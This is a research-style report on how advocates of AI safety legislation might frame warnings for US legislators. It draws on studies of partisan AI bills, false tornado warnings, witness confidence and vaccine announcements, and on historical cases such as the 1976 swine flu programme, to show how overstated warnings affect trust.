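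Cost estimates led Democrats to open more of the emails but made no difference to Republicans. Yet in an earlier survey, legislators had called economic evidence extremely important, and Republicans had said this especially often. Legislators may therefore not respond to the evidence they say will persuade them. A campaign for the 90-day testing bill shouldn't assume that figures on the cost of AI accidents will win over Republicans just because they ask for them.

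### Which public arguments Congress follows

A campaign can also try to reach legislators through public debate. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, Schiff (2024) used statistical models to test whether a rise in public attention to AI predicted a later rise in congressional attention. The study examined about 4.9 million public tweets on AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 by members of Congress.

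Congress followed public discussion of AI in general and of AI as a source of economic innovation, but not of AI's ethical and social implications. Schiff had thought the public might be especially influential on ethics, because ordinary people have first-hand experience of harms such as faulty automated decisions.

This doesn't mean that Congress ignored ethics. The table shows the share of tweets that used each frame, calculated from Schiff's counts.

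| Frame | Public | Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 5% | 28% |
| Innovation | 19% | 28% |
| Competition with other countries | 4% | 13% |

Members of Congress used the ethics frame in a much larger share of their tweets than the public did, so they probably got it from somewhere else. They posted only 413 such tweets in three years, fewer than three a week, and the models could have missed a modest influence in so little data. Schiff also cautions that the method shows the order in which attention shifted but can't prove that the public caused the change. The "ethics" frame combined safety with bias, inequality and human rights. People discussed AI safety as a separate subject much more often after the study period.

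*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff's study of federal AI policy, found that broad ethical statements often failed to become specific policies. Possible reasons include a lack of technically feasible remedies and disagreement about values.

### How an AI bill becomes partisan

The parties tend to agree about AI's risks in general but disagree once someone proposes a particular remedy. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and then studied how three states had passed AI laws. They invited 7,355 legislators, and 129 offices in 44 states responded, a rate of about 2%.

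Of those who answered, 73% thought AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern, including 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans, and 65% thought it was better to start regulating now than to wait. But 67% of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most Republicans preferred lighter oversight. About half of Democrats thought the risks of police use of AI outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans.

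The evidence for this agreement is weaker than the percentages suggest. The sample contained only about 43 Democrats, so the results are consistent with a 20-point gap between the parties, even on the question about ethical risks. Legislators interested in AI may also have been more likely to answer.

Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can cause a partisan divide: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who campaigns for or against the bill, and which existing policy area the bill falls into. The table gives examples from their cases.

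| Trigger | Where the parties mostly agreed | Where they divided |
|---|---|---|
| Problem definition | Secret algorithms (Idaho, 2019) | Racial discrimination (Colorado, 2021) |
| Policy tool | Telling job applicants about AI and getting their consent (Illinois, 2019) | Making employers report applicants' race (Illinois, 2021) |
| Campaigners | Academics, with few organised opponents (Colorado, 2022) | Insurers against civil rights and consumer groups (Colorado, 2021) |
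| Policy field | AI in schools as well as policing (Colorado, 2022) | Insurance regulation (Colorado, 2021) |

The Idaho case shows most clearly how the definition of a problem can matter. The bill concerned software that estimates how risky it is to release a defendant before trial. Its supporters first argued that such software could be racially biased. One legislator denied that this kind of bias existed. A representative of the state's defence lawyers called the bill a "solution in search of a problem" because he thought the existing bail system was the greater injustice.

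The sponsor, Republican Greg Chaney, then changed his argument, saying the main concern was that nobody could see how much weight the software gave to each factor. The bill narrowly made it out of committee. An amendment dropped the requirement to show that the software was free of bias, and required only that the public be able to inspect how it worked. The Republican-dominated legislature passed the amended bill unanimously.

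Chaney's argument was still a moral one. He told the committee that people were becoming desensitised to technology and might accept violations of the constitution because they came "wrapped in technology". Republicans who rejected an argument about racial fairness could accept one about liberty and open government. The division therefore seems to have come from the value of racial fairness in particular and its association with one party. Moral reframing is meant to solve this problem.

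However, Chaney changed the bill as well as the argument. Proving that software is unbiased is expensive and perhaps impossible, and legislators may have objected to that requirement rather than to the word "bias". The bill also had a powerful supporter in the American Bail Coalition, a trade association of bail insurers, which helped to draft it. The software threatened its members' business. Jacobson and colleagues think such companies, which they call "disrupted industries", can persuade Republicans to accept regulation.

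The two Colorado cases also differ in many ways. In 2021, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for large changes, no academics testified, and the vote followed party lines. A year later, a bill that paused new purchases of facial recognition by police and schools won some Republican votes, including from vocal opponents of the insurance bill. Six academics supported it and only two witnesses opposed it.

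The facial recognition bill was in some ways the stricter of the two, so a strict bill does not always divide the parties. Racial discrimination also came up in that debate, but as one of several concerns. The result may have depended on the range of arguments, the academics, or the limited lobbying experience of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company.

Light measures can hide unresolved disagreements among legislators. When Illinois first required employers to tell applicants about AI, Republicans may have been content because the law implicitly approved its use, while Democrats may have seen it as a first step. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against a requirement to report applicants' race, even though it had no enforcement provisions.

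Extinction is not obviously a Republican or Democratic issue, so a warning about it may not provoke partisan opposition, but the proposed remedy still could. A Republican might see a 90-day test by an outside laboratory as product safety, but see a new agency to run the tests as bigger government. A campaign that proposed the agency could therefore lose Republican votes even if its warning offended nobody.

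### Catastrophe warnings in Westminster and Sacramento

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded in its report *Large language models and generative AI* that "apocalyptic concerns about threats to human existence are exaggerated". It thought that they should not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, and that existential risks were highly unlikely to materialise within a decade.

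The committee said that a catastrophe killing more than 1,000 people in the UK was unlikely within three years but that nobody could rule it out. It also recommended mandatory safety tests for high-risk models, saying it would be naive to rely on companies' voluntary promises. Legislators can therefore reject warnings of extinction and still support one of the main policies that people who give those warnings want. The report doesn't show whether the warnings first got the committee interested in safety tests or made its members more reluctant to recommend them.

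California nearly enacted a law in response to warnings of AI catastrophe. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against harms such as mass casualties or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage. Both houses passed it by large margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He argued that smaller models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" while holding back innovation.

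Another opponent, Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, did object to the warning. She wrote to Wiener in August 2024 that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses. This is a version of the distraction argument, but Lofgren was worried about what a law would cover, whereas Hoes and Gilardi looked for distraction among the public and found little sign of it.

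Opponents of the bill also exaggerated. The start-up investor Y Combinator circulated a letter warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The bill's criminal penalty was for perjury, or lying under oath. Wiener replied that nobody would go to jail for failing to predict harm, and he later removed the penalty. Newsom's message doesn't mention jail, so it offers no evidence that the claim influenced him, but he would have had little reason to cite a claim that Wiener had already answered.

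Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. The new bill was still about catastrophe, which it defined as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. But it mainly required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing the earlier bill. Since the two bills gave similar warnings but the second had lighter requirements, this suggests that the first bill's requirements had been the main obstacle. However, Newsom had commissioned an expert report between the two bills, and companies had another year to bargain, which may also explain the different outcome.

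### The fight over state AI laws

In 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove it, had said the provision could let big technology companies continue to exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Republican governors also objected that it took power from the states.

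These arguments were much more about present harms and states' rights than about extinction. Blackburn's list put children first, and warnings about children also did well in message tests on the public. The list also combined a concern that both parties share with one that appeals mainly to Republicans.

The ban's supporters argued that companies could not cope with a patchwork of state laws. A second attempt failed in December 2025, when Congress kept contested AI provisions out of the annual defence bill, according to a memo by the Institute for Family Studies (2026), a conservative think tank. President Trump then issued an executive order, and in March 2026 the White House published a framework for a federal standard that would override state laws.

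In *Patchwork or Consensus?*, Hayden (2026) disputes the argument that states are creating a burdensome patchwork of AI laws. States enacted 136 of the 1,136 AI bills before them in 2025, so counting bills as laws exaggerates the burden about eightfold. The 136 laws can still conflict, and a company might reasonably worry about a few strict ones.

According to Hayden, the administration also defends its framework by warning of "woke" laws in Democratic states, such as the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act. The Colorado law targeted algorithmic discrimination, which Jacobson and colleagues had found to be a partisan subject. The RAISE Act mainly addresses severe harms from the most powerful models. Calling both laws "woke" ties AI safety to an existing dispute between the parties and shows that a campaign can't fully control how legislators will classify its bill.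 New York went ahead with its law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### Why votes can't show which argument worked

Roll-call votes on the ban did not always reflect legislators' views of it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, but that majority included Ted Cruz, the ban's leading supporter there, who voted for removal once it was clear that the ban would fail. In the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene had voted for the budget bill and said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in it. She added that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years and that tying the states' hands was potentially dangerous.

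In speeches and veto messages, politicians choose reasons that will sound good to voters, donors and colleagues. Newsom might have vetoed SB 1047 because its thresholds were badly designed, because AI companies lobbied him, or both. Blackburn might have opposed the ban to protect children or because Tennessee's large music industry wanted protection from AI imitations. Her reference to "creators" fits either explanation.

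Another problem is that Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law. They acknowledge that they can't observe cases where a partisan trigger stopped a bill from passing. Of the 191 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2023, only 14 became law, according to Hatz and colleagues. A study of enacted laws would mostly miss a frame that regularly kills bills in committee, or an exaggerated warning that persuaded a legislator not to introduce a bill at all.

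## What happens to trust when a confident warning proves wrong?

People tend to lose more trust in a speaker whose confident claim proves wrong than in one whose cautious claim proves equally wrong. Experiments with witnesses and vaccine announcements support this fairly directly, while the evidence from weather warnings is mixed. Part of this loss of trust is reasonable, because a failed prediction is evidence about the person who made it.

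### What a non-event tells a listener

Suppose a listener thinks a source is equally likely to be careful or alarmist. A careful source's warnings come true 60% of the time, while an alarmist's come true only 10% of the time. The source then warns of an event that doesn't happen.

Suppose a careful source's warnings come to nothing 40% of the time and an alarmist's 90% of the time, and a reader starts out thinking a source is equally likely to be either. A warning is then 2.25 times as likely to come to nothing if the source is alarmist. When one does, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds that the source is alarmist by 2.25. The odds rise from even to 2.25 to 1, and the probability rises from 50% to 69%. A second warning that comes to nothing multiplies the odds by 2.25 again and raises the probability to 84%.

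The table repeats the calculation for bolder and more modest warnings. The last three columns give the probability that the source is alarmist.

| Event follows a careful source's warning | Event follows an alarmist's warning | After one non-event | After two non-events | After one event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10% | 95% | 99.7% | 10% |
| 60% | 10% | 69% | 84% | 14% |
| 10% | 1% | 52% | 55% | 9% |

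When a source claimed near certainty, one failed warning is almost enough to discredit it. If the source had warned of a 10% chance each time, it would take nine non-events in a row to reduce trust as much as a single one does in the middle row. Giving a low probability therefore protects alarmists as well as careful speakers, because a listener who only ever hears "10%" needs many warnings to find out that the true figure was 1%.

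A deadline also makes a warning easier to disprove. If anyone is still alive in ten years, "AI will kill everyone within ten years" will have been wrong, but "AI will kill everyone" could still come true. Leaving out the date protects the speaker from being proved wrong but gives the listener less information.

The last column matters for AI because a warning that comes true restores trust quickly. Tornado forecasters have a chance to regain trust this way every spring, but people who warn of extinction have to do it with smaller predictions, such as when AI agents will first attack a company without instructions.

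A non-event is also weaker evidence of alarmism if people acted on the warning. If precautions prevent nine out of ten of the warned events, the rates in the middle row fall to 6% and 1%, and a non-event raises the probability of "alarmist" only to 51%. Listeners can make this adjustment only if they know about the precautions and believe they worked.

All this depends on listeners noticing when nothing happens, remembering the warning and holding the speaker responsible, and they may do none of these things.

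### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

Tornado warnings are a good test of how false alarms affect trust because there are many of them and most are false. The US National Weather Service counts a warning as a false alarm if no tornado touches down in the warned area while the warning is in force. Over one five-year period, about 74% of its tornado warnings were false alarms.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared tornadoes across the United States from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

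The obvious explanation is a false-alarm effect, in which people who have heard many empty warnings stop taking shelter. Simmons and Sutter did not test this directly, because they counted casualties and did not measure trust or behaviour. Areas with many false alarms may also differ in ways that their statistical model missed.

For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) telephoned 804 residents of 17 places between 2008 and 2010, in each case within about a month of a tornado or a tornado warning. When asked how often false alarms happened in their area, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% answered 1 or 2. But in most of these areas, more than half of the warnings had been false alarms.

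After the researchers accounted for other factors, people in counties with more false alarms did not report noticeably more of them. But they were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves in the recent storm. In the researchers' model, a false-alarm rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of acting.

It is odd that people's behaviour follows a false-alarm rate they don't perceive. Perhaps they copy neighbours who don't take shelter, or perhaps counties with many false alarms have weaker storms. Trainor and colleagues say that parts of the causal explanation are missing and urge caution about the result. Their response rate was only 11%, and a recent tornado may have made residents view the warnings more favourably.

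The same interviews suggest that people care about why a warning failed. When the researchers asked what a false alarm was, 41% described a reasonable warning that did not come true, such as one for a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning that had no good basis. One said of the forecasters, "they lied to us and they don't know what they're talking about". These two groups of listeners would presumably judge a careful forecaster and a careless one very differently, even if both had the same failure rate for a while.

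People who trusted their local weather providers more also thought there were fewer false alarms. Trust may lead people to overlook false alarms, or people may trust providers more because they have noticed few. If the first explanation is right, a trusted speaker can stay credible after several wrong warnings that would discredit a stranger.

Earlier studies of hurricanes, floods and tornadoes mostly found no false-alarm effect, according to the same paper. It cites an exception by Ripberger and colleagues (2015), who linked false alarms and missed tornadoes to lower trust in the National Weather Service, and lower trust to a weaker response to a hypothetical future warning. False alarms could therefore plausibly affect casualties and behaviour, but the question is unsettled, and there is even less evidence that any effect comes from a loss of trust.

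### Sixty nights of frost warnings

A laboratory experiment can control how often warnings fail. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) describes one in which players looked after a town's roads for 60 winter nights. Each night they saw a temperature forecast and advice from a computerised aid. They could then spend $1,000 of a virtual budget on salt or risk a $5,000 penalty if the road froze. At those prices, it pays to salt whenever the chance of freezing is at least 20%.

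The aid recommended salt at a 10% chance of freezing for some players, and only at 20%, 30% or 40% for others. Eighteen of the 60 nights were freezing.

| Aid recommends salt at | Nights with a recommendation | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Average trust (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 | 0 | 2.33 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 | 2 | 2.63 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 | 6 | 2.74 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 | 11 | 2.76 |

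Players trusted the forecasts more when there were fewer false alarms, but trust varied by less than half a point across the settings. They followed the advice most closely at the two middle settings. A moderate reduction in false alarms, from the 20% setting to the 30% setting, did not significantly change how well they decided or how often they followed the advice. Reducing false alarms can also mean missing more freezes. In the last row, the aid missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

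Players made better decisions and followed the advice more often when the forecast included the probability of freezing than when it gave advice alone. They also trusted the forecasts somewhat more (2.74, against 2.49 for advice alone). A player who reads "25% chance of freezing, salt recommended" can see that the road will probably stay clear, so a clear road in the morning does not make the advice look mistaken.

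The experiment is a limited guide to AI warnings. The players were students who got feedback every night, whereas the public might wait ten years to learn whether a warning about AI was right. Even the most selective aid was wrong more often than it was right, so the results can't show what happens when a source's warnings are rarely wrong.

### Confident witnesses caught in an error

People who warn about AI vary in how confident they sound. Psychologists have studied how confidence affects the credibility of courtroom witnesses. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments that compared confident and unconfident witnesses.

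In a study described in The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, participants judged two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident one more credible. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident one more credible.

Both witnesses had made a mistake, so the reversal came from how confident each had sounded. The mistake had nothing to do with the accident, yet it affected how much participants believed the rest of the testimony. A campaigner who is confidently wrong about a minor point, such as the release date of a new model, might similarly lose credibility on the main one.

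The damage to trust depended on how confident the witness had been about the statement that proved wrong. This suggests that speakers don't have to sound doubtful about everything. Someone could say firmly that AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but be much more tentative about what that implies about extinction.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney followed this up with two experiments in which participants chose between opposing witnesses. Participants looked at whether a witness's confidence matched their accuracy, and credibility depended on whether the witness had been justified in believing what they said. Neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. This fits the tornado interviews, in which many people excused a false alarm if there had been a reason for the warning.

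Tenney and colleagues tested college students, who had no loyalty to the imaginary witness. People who already support a speaker may explain a mistake away, while opponents may hold a much smaller one against the speaker.

### When the reassurance is wrong

In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) tested the same idea for announcements by public officials. In November 2020, before people had heard much about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, they asked 328 British adults to imagine a government representative announcing a vaccine.

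For half the participants, the official confirmed that the vaccine was 60% effective and said it would significantly drive down infections and allow the government to lift restrictions. For the other half, the official gave a range of 50% to 70%, explained that the data did not allow a more precise figure, and said the vaccine would "hopefully" reduce infections. Everyone then read that a week later the most reliable research put its effectiveness closer to 40%.

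The two groups trusted the official equally after the announcement. Trust fell in both groups after the new research, but further among people who had heard the confident version, leaving a gap of d = 0.34 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.55). If trust follows a bell curve, a random person from the cautious group would trust the official more than a random person from the confident group about 60% of the time.

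The 40% figure was also outside the cautious official's range, so that official was wrong too. Admitting uncertainty reduced the loss of trust but did not prevent it.

The effect on vaccination intentions was less clear. Intentions fell more among people who had heard the confident version, but the final gap between the groups was only 0.20 and could be due to chance (p = .07). The people who had heard the confident version also thought the vaccine was slightly less effective (0.22, p = .048), although both groups had read the same new figure.

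The cautious announcement combined a range, an explanation and softer promises, so the researchers can't say which part helped. Participants also only imagined the week between the announcement and the research, and in a real week some would have forgotten what the official said. Their trust in the government's handling of the pandemic started low, averaging 2.1 out of 5, so the results could differ for a speaker people admire.

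The official in this experiment understated the danger by overstating how well people would be protected. Understating a risk can therefore reduce trust too, and a single false assurance may do more damage than a single false alarm. Suppose a disaster follows 1% of a careful source's assurances that something is safe and 10% of a complacent source's. If a source is initially equally likely to be either kind, one disaster raises the probability that it is complacent from 50% to 91%. An AI company that calls its model safe would lose more trust after one accident than a critic who puts the risk at 10% would lose after one year without an accident.

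Batteux and colleagues also review similar tests in other fields. When people learned of a terrorist attack and then saw the forecasts, they found forecasters who had admitted uncertainty more credible and blamed them less. After wrong investment forecasts, people had less trust in forecasters who had not acknowledged uncertainty. But in a study of geological forecasts, admitting uncertainty made no clear difference to forecasters' credibility after unlikely events occurred. Admitting uncertainty seems to help fairly generally, though not in every case.

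### What admitting uncertainty costs at the start

Speakers often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will immediately make people trust them less. Whether they lose trust depends largely on how they express the uncertainty.

In the first experiment in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020), 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. The unemployment text gave an official estimate that 1,484,000 people in the United Kingdom were out of work. One group read only that figure, another also read a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third read that there was some uncertainty and that the figure could be "somewhat higher or lower".

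The table compares the two kinds of uncertainty with the plain figure, across all three topics, in standard deviations.

| | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers of the report |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical range | −0.17 (not significant) | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Vague statement | −0.75 | −0.28 |

The vague statement reduced trust a good deal, while the range had very little effect. In a second experiment, the vague statement again reduced trust in the number but not in its source, so the loss of trust in the number is the more reliable result. Doubling the width of the range made hardly any difference. Readers seem to have paid little attention to it, perhaps because most people don't know what a normal margin of error for unemployment is.

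Unlike these numbers, a warning about AI describes the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) examined both current figures and projections. Its first study told 10,519 people in 12 countries that about 17% of people in their seventies who caught COVID-19 needed hospital care. Adding a range of 10% to 34% made the number seem slightly less trustworthy at most and did not affect trust in its source. The second study, with 2,309 people in the United Kingdom, found that ranges also did little to reduce trust when the figures were projections of future deaths. Saying only that a figure was uncertain, without giving a range, could reduce trust in both the number and its source.

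Small hedging words seem harmless. Kerr and colleagues cite experiments in which "estimated", "around", "may" and "possibly" did not make statements less credible. Telling people that a figure might be wrong without telling them by how much does reduce credibility.

Giving a range can sometimes reduce trust, however. Kerr and colleagues also describe an earlier COVID-19 experiment in which people who saw a forecast of deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists in general than people who saw a single number. The researchers who ran it concluded that a range may be more honest but erodes public confidence. The two results may not conflict, because trusting the source of one number is different from trusting scientists as a group, and the forecast concerned a politically charged subject.

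People also react to ranges in opposite ways. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in several studies of environmental risk, between 25% and 49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. A campaign that gives a range should expect some people to think it is hiding something or doesn't know its subject.

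Much of the uncertainty about AI extinction comes from disagreement among experts, which is different from a margin of error. The unemployment range came from one statistical method, and a bigger survey would narrow it. The researchers in the AI Impacts survey split almost evenly over whether the risk reached 10%, and asking more of them would not make them agree. The experiments on ranges and vague statements did not test such disagreement. A listener might reasonably take it as a sign that nobody knows, so the finding that numerical ranges do little harm to trust may not apply.

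Geoffrey Hinton has said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, although he also gave a figure. In these experiments, open-ended statements of that kind reduced trust. A speaker might make a similar point with less risk to trust by saying, "I'd say 10%, but serious researchers give anything from below 1% to above 50%, and we have no past cases to check against." Like the cautious vaccine official's statement, this gives people numbers and a reason for the uncertainty. People initially trusted that official as much as the confident one.

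### The speaker, the group and the claim

When a warning proves wrong, listeners can lose trust in the person who gave it, in that person's group, or in the claim that there is a danger. Researchers usually measure only one or two of these kinds of trust.

| Study | What the researchers measured | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | Deaths and injuries | Nobody's trust directly |
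| Trainor and colleagues | Protective action, perceived false alarms and trust in local weather providers | Mainly the response to a warning |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Trust in the forecasts and use of the advice | The claim |
| Tenney and colleagues | Credibility of the witness | The speaker |
| Batteux and colleagues | Trust in the official, belief in the vaccine's effectiveness and intention to get it | The speaker and the claim |
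| van der Bles and colleagues, Kerr and colleagues | Trust in a number and in its source | The claim and the speaker |

The table does not cover trust in the group a warner belongs to. AI campaigners often worry most about this kind of trust, because one person's failed prediction might discredit everyone who warns about AI. The main evidence on it in this report is the COVID-19 experiment on trust in scientists, which tested the effect of giving an honest range rather than the effect of a failed prediction.

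How much a failed warning should reduce trust in other campaigners depends on how similar they are to the one who gave it. Suppose a listener has raised the probability that the first campaigner is alarmist from 50% to 69%. If the listener thinks there is an even chance that a second campaigner relies on the same reasoning and has the same faults, the probability that the second one is alarmist rises to about 60%. If the second campaigner publicly rejected the prediction at the time, there is little reason for that probability to rise. Criticising an ally's exaggeration early may therefore protect the rest of the group, although it could also look like a split.

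People can lose trust in a speaker without coming to doubt the danger. In the investment study, people blamed the forecaster but did not pull out of the investment. In the vaccine experiment, trust in the overconfident official also fell more than trust in the vaccine.

If a speaker is sure that an AI catastrophe will happen within ten years and none does, the speaker has been proved wrong, but the danger may have become only somewhat less likely. Suppose a listener gives a 10% chance to a catastrophe within ten years, a 20% chance to one later, and a 70% chance to none. After ten years without one, only the last two possibilities remain, so the chance of a catastrophe is 20 out of 90, or 22%. That is lower than the original total of 30% but slightly higher than the 20% the listener had given to the later period.

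When a confident warning proves wrong, only people who have their own reasons for believing in the danger still have grounds to worry. Someone who was worried only because a famous scientist sounded certain has no reason left once the scientist proves unreliable. Most of the public can't check technical arguments about AI, so many people may be in this position.

Some evidence from the pandemic suggests that distrust can spread to a whole subject. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* surveyed 763 people who were hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians had told them about COVID-19 had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of these, 91% blamed communication they couldn't understand, and 61% felt that important information was missing, including about uncertainties and harms. The respondents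 were already hesitant and were explaining their own attitudes, so some may have given a respectable reason for a view they held anyway.

### Can a correction restore trust?

A speaker whose warning has proved wrong can correct it, explain why it was wrong, or say nothing. If careful sources admit their mistakes more often than alarmists do, then admitting one is evidence that the source is careful.

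Suppose a careful source admits a failed warning 80% of the time and an alarmist does so 20% of the time. After one failure, the listener in the middle row of the opening table thinks there is a 69% chance that the source is alarmist. If the source admits the mistake, that chance falls to 36%, which is lower than the 50% it was before the warning failed. If the source says nothing, it rises to 90%. These figures are invented, and admitting the mistake would not help if listeners thought alarmists did so just as readily. It would also help less if the source admitted the mistake only after a journalist had exposed it.

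Being right later may not restore trust. In an earlier version of the road-salting game, some players got poor forecasts in the first part and better ones later, and their trust did not recover. They had no explanation for the early errors, so the result is better evidence about waiting for trust to return than about correcting a mistake openly.

Kreps and colleagues found that leaders look more hypocritical when they abandon a moral position than a pragmatic one, so whether the original warning was moral or pragmatic may also affect how much a correction damages trust. A campaigner who said that a company was about to kill people's children will probably find it harder to revise the date than one who said that the risk justified the cost of testing. A moral claim that doesn't depend on the date, such as that nobody should face the danger without having agreed to it, would not need correcting.

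The vaccine experiment could be adapted to test this. One group would learn the 40% figure from the official, who would explain why the first estimate was too high, while another group would find it in the research themselves. If the researchers also asked about trust in other officials and in vaccines generally, they could see whether the correction protects that trust too or only trust in the official who made it.

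## Did overstated warnings damage earlier causes?

Overstated warnings have reduced trust in some earlier causes, but the best-documented losses were among particular groups, and there is little evidence of lasting harm to policy. The four cases here are the US swine flu programme of 1976, Paul Ehrlich's famine predictions, two controversies in climate science, and the year-2000 computer problem. Researchers seem to have surveyed the public's trust only in the climate case.

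### Swine flu in 1976

In January 1976 a type of influenza that normally infects pigs spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Thirteen men fell ill, one of whom died, and blood tests suggested the virus had infected up to 500. Scientists believed a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. They looked for outbreaks elsewhere but found none.

Neustadt and Fineberg (1978), in *The Swine Flu Affair*, reconstructed the government's response from files and interviews. They found that the warning became more alarming as it moved up through the government.

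| Date in 1976 | Who | What they thought or wrote about an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Scientific advisers, privately | Mostly a 2% to 20% chance |
| 13 March | David Sencer, head of the Center for Disease Control (CDC) | "a strong possibility" |
| 15 March | David Mathews, the health secretary | Evidence that it "will" come, and projections of a million American deaths |

The advisers never compared figures. Few expected the disease to be severe. An adviser who thought it had a 2% chance of spreading and a 2% chance of being as deadly as in 1918 would have put the chance of both at 1 in 2,500.

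Leaving out the numbers also made the warning hard to revise. By July there had been no new cases for months, and most specialists sensed that the risk was falling. But when President Gerald Ford asked whether anything had changed, his senior health official said no, because a pandemic was still "possible" and its probability still "unknown". So Ford continued with his plan to vaccinate the whole country.

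More than 40 million people had the vaccine between October and mid-December, twice as many as in any earlier flu season. The pandemic never came. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December because vaccinated people seemed more likely to develop Guillain-Barré syndrome, which can cause paralysis. The risk of developing it was about 1 in 105,000, and the risk of dying from it was about 1 in 2 million.

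Doctors, journalists and members of Congress came to remember the programme as a fiasco. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists considered above suspicion, and that it had now lost this status. In *Reflections*, their chapter on the lessons of the affair, they predicted that people would accuse the CDC of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new in preventive medicine.

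They thought the effect on the general public was small and possibly positive, since millions of people may have heard of flu vaccination for the first time. But they admitted nobody had good information about this. Their evidence on trust came mainly from interviews with insiders, some of whom were still upset a year later.

It is also hard to say how much of the damage the exaggeration caused, because the programme had long delays and a dangerous side effect. In October, three elderly people died soon after being vaccinated at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states briefly stopped vaccinating. Investigators found no link between the deaths and the vaccine, but the share of people who planned to get vaccinated gradually fell from then on.

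Sencer lost his job in February 1977, but the policy of vaccinating people against flu fared better. A year later the new administration asked for money to vaccinate people at high risk, which would give flu the place among federal vaccination programmes that specialists had long wanted for it. Neustadt and Fineberg stopped following events in March 1978, so they could only guess that the CDC would need some years to recover its reputation.

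The programme would have had critics anyway. Budget officials already suspected Sencer of inflating his requests, and some Democrats saw the affair as further proof of Republican incompetence. But the CDC also lost the trust of the journalists, who had previously admired it.

At the March meeting one adviser, Russell Alexander, had asked what evidence would make the government stop and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. Neustadt and Fineberg think the government should have made the vaccine at once but waited for another outbreak before injecting anyone. Officials could then have warned of a pandemic in March and stood down in the autumn without breaking a promise.

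### *The Population Bomb*

*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford University biologist Paul Ehrlich, opens with an unqualified claim: "The battle to feed all of humanity is over." The passage, quoted in Reason's *More Paul Ehrlich Revisionism*, goes on to say that hundreds of millions of people will starve to death in the 1970s. The book sold more than 2 million copies, according to The Conversation, and Ehrlich appeared on *The Tonight Show* more than 20 times.

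The world's population was growing faster and faster in 1968, so it was reasonable to worry about food, though not to be certain that it would run short. Genetic Literacy Project (2026), in a hostile article published after Ehrlich's death, points out that new kinds of wheat and rice were already starting to transform harvests when he wrote. Over the past 60 years, food supplies have grown faster than the population on every continent.

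Ehrlich later defended the book by telling Voice of America that measures taken after he and others raised the alarm had reduced the number of large famines. He also said that famine had become "dispersed", with 10 to 15 million people dying each year who would have lived on an adequate diet. But ten years of deaths at that rate would total 100 to 150 million, fewer than he had predicted for the 1970s. The first defence is stronger, because people can act on a warning and prevent the disaster. However, the new crops were already spreading before his book came out, so they were not a response to it.

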